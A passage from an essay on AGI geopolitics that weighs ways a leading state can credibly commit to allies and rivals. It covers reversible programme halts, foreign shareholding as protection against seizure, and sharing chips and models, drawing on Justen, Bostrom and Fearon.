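Justen also suggests small, reversible steps. For example, China could halt its frontier programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the United States cheated. This works while progress is slow, but if the leader's models have been improving themselves, a programme halted for two years may be impossible to restart in time.

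Bostrom would rely on shareholders inside the United States to protect foreign owners. If wealthy and influential Americans own the AGI company alongside foreigners, they have a reason to oppose its seizure. This protection may hold better than a new treaty because it uses property law that Americans already depend on. It is weaker against measures aimed only at foreigners, since American shareholders could gain if, for example, Congress forced foreign owners to sell their shares cheaply.

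Fearon points to a different remedy, in which the rising state gives away some of the sources of its new strength. In the example based on Powell's formula, if the United States could secure all later profits alone, it could credibly offer only $1 trillion. If it gave its allies enough chips, expertise and model copies that it could secure only 80% of them alone, its credible offer would rise to $2.8 trillion and the allies would join. Justen calls this sharing power. It would make the promise believable because the allies could defend their share, but it would also increase the risk of theft and require the United States to give up part of the lead that made it the strongest partner.
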